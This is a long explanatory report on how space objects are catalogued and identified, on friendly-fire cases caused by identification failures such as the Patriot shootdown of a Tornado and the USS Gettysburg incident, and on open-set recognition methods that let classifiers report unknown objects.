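CelesTrak lists only nine objects of unknown origin largely because the American catalogue generally leaves out an object until someone has traced it to a launch. The rest are in a separate list of analyst objects, which McDowell reports stood at 17,600 in February 2022. U.S. Space Forces - Space's *How S4S-CJFSC supports human spaceflight, NASA* (2026) put the total that the military tracks at nearly 50,000 in February 2026. Analyst objects probably account for most of the difference between that figure and CelesTrak's total.

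ESA combines the American data with a Russian catalogue and counts an object as unidentified if nobody can trace it to a launch and establish its nature. By that definition, about a quarter of the objects it lists are unidentified, nearly all of them in high orbits or in elongated ones that reach far from Earth. Only 45 are in low orbit, but ESA relies on the public American data there, so the same entry rule has probably excluded many others before ESA counts them.

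Trackers also lose objects they have already identified. CelesTrak lists 2,056 as lost, 1,935 of them debris. Some of these may be tracked again under new numbers in the analyst list. McDowell found a handful of objects that had moved from old analyst numbers into the main catalogue, but had not searched systematically.

### The car that became an asteroid

On 2 January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the world's official list of asteroids, mistakenly announced a Tesla Roadster and the rocket stage attached to it as a new asteroid, 2018 CN41. SpaceX had launched the car into orbit around the Sun in 2018 as a test payload. The object's orbit came within 240,000 km of Earth, closer than the Moon. The centre published the announcement at 23:52 UTC and withdrew it at 16:13 the next day, according to The Watchers (2025).

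*Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (Astronomy, 2025) explains how the centre mistook the Roadster for an asteroid. A Turkish amateur, identified only as G., had written software to search the centre's public archive for observations of the same object by different telescopes. It linked several sightings of 2018 CN41, and he calculated an orbit that fitted them. The centre then ran its usual check, a program called sat_id that compares an object's observed position with those of known satellites, but the program did not find the Roadster. Further review also missed it, because the car orbits the Sun and most satellites orbit the Earth. Its path was also unusual for a spacecraft, because it had no destination and overshoots the orbit of Mars.

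G. himself raised the alarm after he plotted the orbit in three dimensions and it reminded him of the route that spacecraft take to Mars, which he knew partly from a video game. He compared the object's close approaches to Earth and Mars with the dates of known missions, found no match, and nearly gave up before asking on an astronomers' mailing list. McDowell recognised the rocket stage, and G. told the centre.

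The orbit was good enough for McDowell to identify the object from it. The mistake was in the centre's procedure, which treated an object as natural if it matched no spacecraft. The American catalogue leaves an unmatched object unnamed until someone explains it.

The information needed to identify the car was already available. Astronomers had flagged it correctly in 2018, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had its trajectory in a public database. The centre's director, Matthew Payne, blamed "a rare confluence of factors". That seems generous, given that the centre had listed and deleted at least four other spacecraft or rocket stages between 2020 and 2022, and deleted one more, a stage from a 1976 solar mission, in August 2025. In 2007, after listing the European probe Rosetta as an asteroid, the centre asked for a single source of positions for distant spacecraft, but nobody has yet provided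 one. Payne told Astronomy that the centre and the laboratory were working on a system to filter out artificial objects that do not orbit the Earth.

### Russia's satellites within satellites

SpaceX publicised its launch as widely as it could, but Russia has revealed much less about a series of military satellites that release smaller satellites.

After Russia launched Kosmos-2519 on 23 June 2017, American radars found three objects. One, in a lower orbit, was probably the rocket's second stage. The other two were circling together at about 660 km and appeared to be a satellite and the Volga upper stage that had delivered it. But RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-2-1v launches a secret satellite* reports, citing Russian industry sources, that telemetry showed Volga braking on schedule that day to re-enter. If so, the second object of the pair was either an extra satellite or a catalogue entry that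 mixed early sightings of Volga with later ones of something else. Radar tracks alone had not revealed this discrepancy. RussianSpaceWeb regards a manoeuvre by the first object a month later as confirmation, though it is better evidence about the first object than about the second.

On 23 August the Russian defence ministry announced that Kosmos-2519 had released a small craft to inspect another Russian satellite. The Americans catalogued the craft within 24 hours. Its orbit ran from 650 to 670 km, while that of Kosmos-2519 ran from 649 to 668 km, and both orbits had the same tilt. When an unmatched object appears that close to a satellite that is still in its place, there is little doubt that it came from that satellite.

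The next release, on 30 October, surprised observers, according to The Space Review's *Project Nivelir*. The inspector, by then named Kosmos-2521, released an object of its own, and the low point of that object's orbit dropped by about 100 km. In July 2020 a later inspector, Kosmos-2543, ejected a similar object, which Russia never registered with the United Nations.

Matching objects to their official names was harder than tracing where they came from. In July 2019 one rocket launched four satellites. Two were passive targets for calibrating radars, and the other two, both active, soon began a long series of close approaches to each other. US Space Command catalogued one of the active pair as Kosmos-2538, a name Russia had given to one of the passive targets. Russia's later registration with the United Nations showed that it was Kosmos-2536. Trackers had followed the object correctly, but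 more tracking could not have revealed its official name.

One of the two satellites shed about two dozen pieces of debris. Space Command named Kosmos-2535 as the source, but The Space Review suspects Kosmos-2536. The satellites were flying so close together, and the pieces scattered so widely, that the orbits may not be enough to identify which one shed them.

### What an orbit can show about purpose

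Orbit data can show where an object is, where it will go if left alone, and how much its speed has changed. For instance, lowering one side of a 650 km orbit by 100 km takes a change of about 27 metres a second. If the speed changed before the first good track, the data cannot show whether the parent satellite ejected the object or the object fired its own motor. The Space Review describes the October 2017 event as a manoeuvre in one passage and as a high-speed ejection in another.

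Even routine manoeuvres are ambiguous. ESA notes that avoiding a collision can look much like an ordinary course correction, as can venting leftover fuel at the end of a mission. ESA prefers to accept this ambiguity rather than read too much into the data.

Orbits can still provide some evidence of intent. Tilting a low orbit by one degree requires a velocity change of about 130 metres a second, which uses a lot of fuel, so satellites rarely share an orbital plane by accident. Kosmos-2542, launched in November 2019, shared a plane with USA 245, an American spy satellite. In February 2020, according to RussianSpaceWeb, an observer named Janssen calculated that the distance between them was varying from 655 to 1,341 km. He expected it to grow for several days and then shrink to between 539 and 1,210 km by the end of the month. A later Russian satellite, Kosmos-2576, has manoeuvred regularly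 to keep pace with another American satellite. Russia probably chose to keep these satellites near the American ones.

Russia has described the missions as inspection and as research into protecting and servicing satellites, but the Pentagon believes that the objects released in 2017 and 2020 were anti-satellite weapons. The approaches and releases would fit either explanation, and The Space Review points out that the techniques for approaching a target are also useful for repairing one. Its case for a weapon relies heavily on Russian procurement documents, which name a Moscow institute as the prime contractor. The institute's only known earlier work in space was making explosive charges for a Soviet anti-satellite system.

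## How does software decide what an object is, and how does it go wrong?

A crew defending an airbase or a ship may have about a minute to decide what is flying towards them, whereas analysts have had years to argue about what Russia's inspector satellites are for. The crew therefore relies on software to classify the object. The software uses a few kinds of evidence, and an ordinary fault can remove the most useful kind.

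### What the software has to go on

A track includes an object's speed, altitude and path, which rule out many types of object. An object moving at 3,000 metres a second at an altitude of 100 km is not an airliner. Speed and path help less when different types of object move alike. For example, a jet descending towards an airbase and a missile diving at a nearby radar can follow similar paths for a while.

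Radar echoes add information about size and shape. CSIS notes that Cobra Dane classifies objects more accurately than the lower-frequency early-warning radars, and that the TPY-2, which uses an even higher frequency, can show which type of missile an enemy has fired. Infrared sensors measure how bright a rocket's exhaust is and how long its motor burns.

Friendly aircraft can also identify themselves. In Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a ship or radar site sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, distinguishes this cooperative identification from methods that need no help from the target. Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy should not have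 the code. If there is no reply, the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder, or the equipment that sent the signal could be faulty.

### Rules and stored examples

Software can turn this evidence into a label by applying fixed rules. A hypothetical rule might label a track as an incoming missile if it is faster than 250 metres a second, is losing height, is heading almost straight for the radar and gives no IFF reply. Developers can write such a rule for a weapon nobody has seen in flight, as long as they can guess roughly how it will behave. To be safe, they will tend to set wide limits, which catch more missiles but also mislabel more aircraft.

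The other way is to compare the new object with stored examples. CSIS explains that records of how a missile looked and behaved in past launches help Cobra Dane identify it the next time. The warning satellites of 1980 compared what they detected with the heat signatures of Soviet missiles. Hart and Goldwater add that crews had to evaluate any signature that resembled a missile's too closely to ignore. A fire that happened to resemble an old missile could therefore get a crew's attention, while a new missile that didn't could escape it. Most new missiles probably looked enough like old ones to be noticed, since every large rocket motor produces a very hot plume, but the method does not guarantee this.

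Suppose the software stores the average burn time and brightness of three types of rocket. Launches of the same type vary, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds in burn time and 5 units in brightness. A new kind of missile then burns for 100 seconds with a brightness of 30. The software scores each measurement against each type's averages, much as a tracker scores a detection, and adds the two scores for each type.

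| Type on file | Burn time | Brightness | Score of the new missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missile | 60 s | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless research rocket | 40 s | 10 | 52 |
| Long-range missile | 180 s | 60 | 100 |

The lowest score is the best match, so software that has to choose one of the three types will label this object a short-range missile, with very high apparent confidence. If the three types are equally likely beforehand and the measurements follow bell curves, the odds of a short-range missile over a research rocket are e^((52 − 20)/2), or about 9 million to 1. But the match is poor, since a real short-range missile would score 20 or more only about once in 22,000 launches, and the odds are high because the other two types fit even worse.

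How much harm this does depends on which type is nearest. If nobody had recorded the short-range missile, the research rocket would be the best match and the software would label a weapon harmless. The false launch report of October 1979, caused by a falling rocket body, seems to be the same kind of error in reverse, with a harmless object labeled a threat.

A cutoff would catch the new missile in this example. The software could use 9.2, the tracker's 99% threshold for two measurements, and report an object as unknown if it scores higher than that against every type. It would then also report about 1% of familiar launches as unknown. Classifiers that learn their own features from data need more elaborate ways to abstain.

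### The Tornado, 2003

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. The most detailed public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem airbase and had just begun its descent when the missile hit it, at a little under 18,000 feet.

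The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but their rules also let them fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot's software identified these by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

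The crew's screen therefore showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, rather than an echo they had to interpret. The battery interrogated the track and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little training in recognising false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

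IFF should have prevented the shootdown, but it failed on both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, which was unencrypted, while Mode 4 was encrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered an interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. There was a procedure for flying home without a working IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it. The board was sure that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the aircraft. Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

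The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

The two governments described the cause differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which directed the war, said the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the jet, and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. In a written statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said there was no single cause, and listed the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement as well as the IFF failure. The British account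 seems fairer, because even with a failed transponder, the Tornado would not have been mistaken for a missile if the criteria had been narrower.

The board made 12 recommendations, and the commander who reviewed its work added three. They included having every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and making the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail. The ministry reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The published ones mostly concern aircraft, planning and airspace, presumably because the RAF had no authority over Patriot's software.

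### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot, which had done well as a missile defence. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

But Patriots had also destroyed two coalition aircraft. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died, in April 2003. The Defense Science Board says the aircraft was mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command said operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. Their agreement would have been weak evidence that they were right if they all relied on the same kind of radar and software.

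The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared much less data than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot ran largely automatically, with operators who had learned to trust it. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

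An invented example shows how much the ratio matters. Suppose IFF fails on 2% of friendly flights and all nine missiles meet every test.

| Test | Friendly flights that meet it | Missiles that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 820 | 9 |
| No reply, and fits a narrow rule that 1 friendly flight in 1,000 fits | about 1 | 9 |
| No reply, and fits a broad rule that 1 friendly flight in 100 fits | about 8 | 9 |

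About 99% of the silent objects would be friendly, so silence alone would be a very bad reason to fire. Under the broad rule, nearly half of the objects labeled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. If there were 900 missiles among the same flights, less than 1% of those labels would be wrong. The same software can therefore work well in the war its designers expected and be dangerous in one with far fewer missiles.

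The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and connecting the air-defence systems properly. It also wanted to give operators more control over a battery's major actions, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

More than twenty years later, a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets even though the ship's screens had marked the jet as unknown.

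The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking the ships with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The second missed the other jet by about 100 feet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which follows the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

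The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had reduced the main radar's coverage while the ship's helicopter was landing, and it stayed reduced until shortly before the engagements. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead had a radar fault. The cruiser's IFF system had been failing on and off throughout the cruise. Passages from the investigation in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe stale IFF returns on the display and a failure to show Mode 5 returns. Mode 5 is the successor to Mode 4, which had worked badly in Iraq.

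Ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities over a radio network called Link 16. The Gettysburg's connection had been poor for weeks, and that evening Link 16 went down for about three hours. It came back, but investigators still listed a problem with the messages each aircraft sends to report its own position and identity.

Aegis is the system that combines a warship's sensor data and controls its weapons. A Navy officer told reporters that the way Aegis worked with identification friend or foe (IFF) systems was faulty across the fleet, not just on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

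Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had already given a more specific account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that three kinds of message were getting stuck in the ship's software: IFF replies, aircraft position reports and reports from electronic-warfare operators. According to Eyer, one operator did receive a valid IFF reply from the jet. Another recognised its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report never got through. Eyer relied on unnamed sources. The official findings support him on the faulty IFF and the position reports, which makes the rest of his account more believable but does not confirm it.

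The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The cruiser had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when aircraft would leave and return. Some believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a planned ten-day joint exercise had been cut to two days because no refuelling ship was available, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

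After the first launch, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer overseeing the battle for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire.

The investigation judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to The Washington Times (2025), investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It leaves out the equipment and software faults, which Navy officers discussed with reporters on the same day. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions.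 The captain had information that should have stopped him, but the faults had removed the evidence that would normally have identified the jets.

### The F-16 near Hormuz, 2026

The 2026 war with Iran has produced at least one official finding of friendly fire. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot survived. Central Command's preliminary investigation attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

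Before that finding, an unnamed US official said that protecting ships in the strait meant flying close to drones and missiles, which made it "hard to tell what's what". The official added that near misses with friendly fire were common there, according to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). The case is not yet evidence about classification because, although misidentification would be an obvious explanation, "incorrect targeting" could also mean that a weapon locked on to the wrong object after everyone had identified both correctly.

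### Who makes the forced choice

When software has to assign every track to a known category, it puts an unfamiliar object in the closest one, even if the match is poor. This happens to the new missile in the worked example, and it probably happened to the rocket body in 1979. It describes the cases of the Tornado and the Gettysburg's jets less well.

Allied forces had flown these aircraft, Tornados and F/A-18s, for decades, and any sensible list of categories would have included them. They looked odd because the evidence that normally identified them was missing, so adding more types to the file would not have helped.

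The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, rather than just being the nearest match, so a cutoff for poor matches would not have rejected it. Tighter criteria might have, at the risk of missing some real missiles. The software could also have treated the lack of a reply as no evidence either way, instead of counting it towards a hostile label.

The Gettysburg's software allowed the label "unknown", which was correct for the jets because there was no usable IFF reply or position report. After a night of real attacks, the crew believed no friendly aircraft were still flying and took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Rules of engagement can also lead people to treat an unknown object as hostile. Eyer writes that ships under attack have orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", which includes objects the software has correctly labeled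 unknown.

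## Can software recognise that it does not know what an object is?

The Gettysburg's software could label a track "unknown", and did so for the returning jets. Many classifiers that learn from data have no such label, and adding one can be difficult. In the rocket example, a simple cutoff was enough to reject the new missile because the developers had chosen two measurements and knew how much each normally varied. A neural network learns its own measurements, often hundreds of them, and its usual confidence figure omits the information that a cutoff needs.

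### Why the confidence figure misleads

A neural network learns to classify from labeled examples. For each object it calculates one score per known type, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a type = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all known types

The table shows invented scores for two objects, one familiar and one of a new type.

| | Short-range missile | Long-range missile | Research rocket |
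|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object, scores | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar object, probabilities | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| New type, scores | −4 | −7 | −8 |
| New type, probabilities | 94% | 5% | 2% |

The first object fits the short-range missile well. The second fits nothing well, since all its scores are low, but it gets the same 94% because the percentage depends only on the differences between scores. Lowering every score by 8 divides the top and bottom of the formula by the same number, which cancels out.

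*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score, so a high figure can hide a poor match, as the odds of 9 million to 1 did in the rocket example. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probabilities also have to add up to 100% across the known types, which leaves none for unknown types.

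A classifier's confidence can rise as an object becomes less like anything familiar. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that separates bicycles from aeroplanes with a dividing line and treats distance from the line as confidence. It labels an object far out on the aeroplane side with high confidence, even if the object looks nothing like an aeroplane. Softmax can do the same. If a more extreme object doubles the first set of scores to 8, 2 and 0, the probability of the top-scoring class rises to 99.7%.

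### Chow's rule

The oldest remedy lets the classifier abstain when its best probability is too low. Chow's rule sets the threshold from the costs. If the best probability is p, a label has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Abstaining is cheaper when:

p < 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of a wrong label)

If a wrong label is 10 times as bad as an abstention, the software should abstain when its probability for the most likely label is below 90%. It would then label both objects in the table. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 95% and it would abstain on both. No threshold separates the familiar object from the new one, because their probabilities are identical.

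The rule is the best possible if the probabilities are right and every object belongs to a known type. It works well for a track that could be either of two familiar missiles. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that Chow set out to handle this kind of ambiguity, and that rejecting an object that belongs to none of the types is a different problem.

### Measuring distance from known examples

In open-set recognition, the software has to label known types of object and reject types that were absent from training. Out-of-distribution detection is a broader term for flagging any input unlike the training data, which could include a known type of missile seen through a damaged sensor.

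One simple method is to put the threshold on the highest raw score instead of the probability. That would separate the 4 from the −4 in the example. But training with softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so nothing ensures that an unfamiliar object will have low scores.

Another method uses the network's internal measurements, called features, from the step just before the scores. The software stores the features of its training examples and measures how far a new object's features are from the nearest stored ones. It abstains if this distance is greater than it would be for, say, 99% of known objects. The rocket example used the same kind of cutoff, but with burn time and brightness instead of learned measurements.

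The weakness arises in training, when a network keeps the features that help it tell the training types apart and may discard the rest. If burn time alone separated three rockets, the network could learn to ignore brightness. It would then treat a new missile with a typical burn time as a known type, even if its brightness were extraordinary.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, combines distances with the usual scores. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out the steps in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*:

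1. For each known type, average the score lists of its training examples.
2. Measure how far the examples lie from that average, and fit a curve to the distances. The curve is a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values.
3. For a new object, use the curve to estimate how extreme its distance from each of the likeliest types is, and reduce those types' scores accordingly.
4. Give the amount removed to an extra "unknown" type, then apply softmax to the longer list.

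Suppose the software gives an object a score of 4 for short-range missile, and 1 and 0 for two other classes. The object is so far from the average short-range missile that the software moves 90% of the top score to "unknown", which leaves 0.4 for short-range missile and gives "unknown" 3.6. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of about 88% in this simplified version, which adjusts only the top score. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, OpenMax could reject many misleading images that an ordinary network labeled with confidence.

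### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible types with a guarantee. The developers set aside some labeled examples that the network did not train on, and calculate how odd each one looks for its own type. When a new object arrives, the software calculates how odd it would look as each known type. If there are 99 set-aside short-range missiles and only two look at least as odd as the new object, the object gets a value of (2 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 3%, for that type. The software lists every type with a value above a chosen level, such as 5%. If two types are on the list, the object is ambiguous. If the list is empty, the object fits no known type, which amounts to reporting it as unknown.

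At that level, the list will include the true type at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is unusually strong because it holds even if the data do not follow a bell curve and the software's probabilities are inaccurate. It does require exchangeability, which means that the new object must come from the same source as the set-aside examples, so that shuffling it in among them would make no statistical difference.

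An object of a new type breaks that assumption. Its true type is not among the options, so the list can never include it. The guarantee still limits how often the software wrongly rejects known objects, but not how often it labels a new missile as a known type.

The assumption can also fail for known types when the equipment changes. Radio fingerprinting identifies individual transmitters by small quirks in their signals. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) warns that differences between receivers distort those signals enough to make rejection thresholds unreliable. A warning network that adds a new batch of satellites would presumably need to recheck its thresholds.

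### Why no method can catch every new type

If a new missile produces the same sensor readings as a known one, with the same frequency, any rule based on those readings will reject both at the same rate. A rule that rejects 99% of the new missiles will also reject 99% of the known ones. Better training cannot help, because the readings do not differ between the two types.

When a new type's readings differ only a little from a known type's, the result depends on what the designers assumed. In the next table, the new type is one standard deviation brighter or dimmer than the known one, brightness follows a bell curve, and the designers allow the software to reject 1% of known launches.

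| Launches the software rejects | New type caught, if brighter | New type caught, if dimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually bright ones | 9% | less than 0.1% |
| Unusually dim ones | less than 0.1% | 9% |
| Both | 6% | 6% |

For the brighter type, no rule using brightness alone can catch more than 9% without rejecting more known launches. Catching 90% would mean rejecting 61% of known launches. If designers guess the wrong direction, the rule catches almost nothing.

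Open-set methods also depend on a guess of this kind, usually that new types will look different from all the known ones. Mahdavi and Carvalho describe a common way to formalise it, called open-space risk. A classifier treats a region of possible inputs as one type, and the risk is the share of that region that lies far from any training example. Designers try to shrink that share without rejecting too many real members of the type. This protects against strange objects but does little against an object that closely resembles a known one, which an enemy has good reason to build.

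### Experiments with drone signals

Gao and colleagues used radio recordings of 24 types of drone and flight controller, plus recordings of background noise. They trained a classifier on 20 of these 25 classes and held out the other five, the DJI Phantom 3 and four flight controllers. To train the classifier to reject unfamiliar signals, they used a second network to generate fake ones, kept those the classifier got wrong, and retrained only the classifier's final layer with those fakes as an extra "unknown" class. They compared this method with others, including S3R and UIOS.

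| Method | Held-out signals caught | Known signals labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 96% | 95% |
| OpenMax on the same network | 94% | 95% |
| S3R | 99% | 91% |
| UIOS | 94% | 95% |
| UIOS rejection rule on the new network | 0% | 94% |
| New method without noise removal | 65% | 95% |

These results are good, even for plain OpenMax, but the last two rows are worrying. A rejection rule that worked on one network caught nothing when the researchers attached it to another. Without the step that removes noise from the recordings, the new method missed about a third of the held-out signals. Its accuracy on known signals hardly changed, so an operator who checked only familiar drones would not have noticed the problem.

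The published rates imply that the new method wrongly rejected about 5% of known signals. In the test, where roughly a fifth of the signals were unknown, this made 16% of its "unknown" reports wrong. New types would be much rarer in service. If 100 of every 100,000 objects were a new type, the software would catch 96 of them and wrongly reject about 5,000 familiar ones. Only about 2% of its "unknown" reports would then be correct, and a crew might learn to ignore them.

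The recordings were also easier than most real ones. For 15 of the types, the drone hovered indoors 5 metres from the receiver. The dataset includes outdoor flights at medium and long distances, but the researchers left them out because some of the signals were too weak to use.

### Lookalikes

Chen and colleagues tested how well rejection methods catch the unknown objects that a classifier is most confident about. They used ordinary photographs, which are easier to collect than radar images, and trained the classifier on 50 aircraft variants while holding out another 50. They then took the photographs of held-out variants that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, and counted how many each rejection method accepted as known.

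A softmax threshold accepted 87% of the confident unknowns, even though it rejected 48% of the known aircraft. Several newer methods accepted over 95% of the confident unknowns. When a much better image network replaced the original, the share of known aircraft that the software accepted and labeled correctly rose from 10% to 50%, but the share of confident unknowns that it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%.

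The researchers' own method checks whether an object belongs to the type that the classifier proposes, for example by testing whether it is close enough to that type's training examples and clearly closer to them than to any other type's. The method uses only the weakest result from these checks, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. It combines this with a measure of how poorly the object fits the known aircraft as a whole. The method accepted only 7% of the confident unknowns, but it rejected 70% of the known aircraft. On photographs of birds, it accepted 20% of the confident unknowns and rejected 41% of the known birds. Software that reports most familiar objects as unknown would be nearly useless to a missile-warning crew.

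### Experiments with radar and infrared images

Another difficulty with radar images is that the software may rely on the background instead of the target. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for over 25 years. A modern network labels 99% of the test images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and a network trained on those frames still got 73% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground differed enough between vehicles for the network to identify them from it.

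A newer dataset, with 40 civilian vehicles in several locations, had the same flaw. A network trained on two of its locations scored 97% there and 23% in three new ones. When Shaya retrained the network on the vehicles alone, its score in the new locations rose to 31%, so the background had been causing some of its errors.

Shaya also tested the network on vehicles viewed from angles missing from their training images. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised 22% of vehicles when every type had the gap. When only a few types had it, the network recognised 9% of those vehicles and mostly assigned them to types with complete images. This suggests that improving the data on familiar objects can make the remaining unfamiliar ones harder to recognise, although the vehicles with gaps were not new types.

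*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applies OpenMax to radar range profiles, which show how strongly each part of a target reflects along the line of sight. In a test that included jamming, the software accepted 99.75% of known targets, wrongly rejecting 1 in 400. Its AUROC was 91%, which means that it gave a randomly chosen unknown target a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen known one 91% of the time. The share of unknown targets it caught could be much lower. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, a setting that rejected so few known targets would catch only about 17% of unknown ones.

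Earlier experiments on military vehicles had similar limits. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) used visible and thermal images of eight vehicle types. The researchers trained on five types and held out three at random, then repeated this with different choices. Their method checked the main network's label with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known type. On thermal images, its AUROC was 96% at 1,000 metres and 88% at 3,000 metres, where the vehicles look smaller. A plain softmax threshold scored only about two points lower at each distance, so it has some value against unknowns that differ clearly from the known types.

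Two years later, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on seven MSTAR vehicle types and held out the other three, including the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier. The test was demanding because the known types included the related T-62 and BTR-60. For each known type, the network learned a reference point representing everything outside that type, and the software rejected objects as unknown if they were too close to these points. Its overall accuracy was 89%, compared with 74% for OpenMax.

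A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well the software rejects unfamiliar vehicles, though. About 24% of the test images showed held-out vehicles. If accuracy means the share of images handled correctly, software that identified every known vehicle but never abstained would score 76%, which is higher than OpenMax's score. Shaya's finding is another reason for doubt, because if each vehicle in MSTAR has its own patch of ground, the software may have rejected some held-out vehicles because of the ground.

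### How far these tests are from missiles

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers used a single dataset and hid some of the object types from the software. The data on the hidden types therefore came from the same sensor, and usually the same places, as the data on the known ones. A new missile could be seen in different weather, from an unfamiliar angle or by a new satellite, so the software might have to deal with a new type and new conditions at once.

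MSTAR also provides between 232 and 299 training images for each vehicle, but an intelligence agency may have observed a new missile in flight only a few times. Researchers usually choose their held-out types at random or for convenience, whereas an enemy can disguise a missile or add decoys. Classified tests may be more realistic, but the public results do not provide a miss rate for new missiles, and no set of held-out types can represent every possible type.

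### The Space Force's false tracks

A more immediate use of machine learning for the Space Force is removing false tracks. Sodders (2023) reported in the official news release *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. By those figures, five or six events a month are real.

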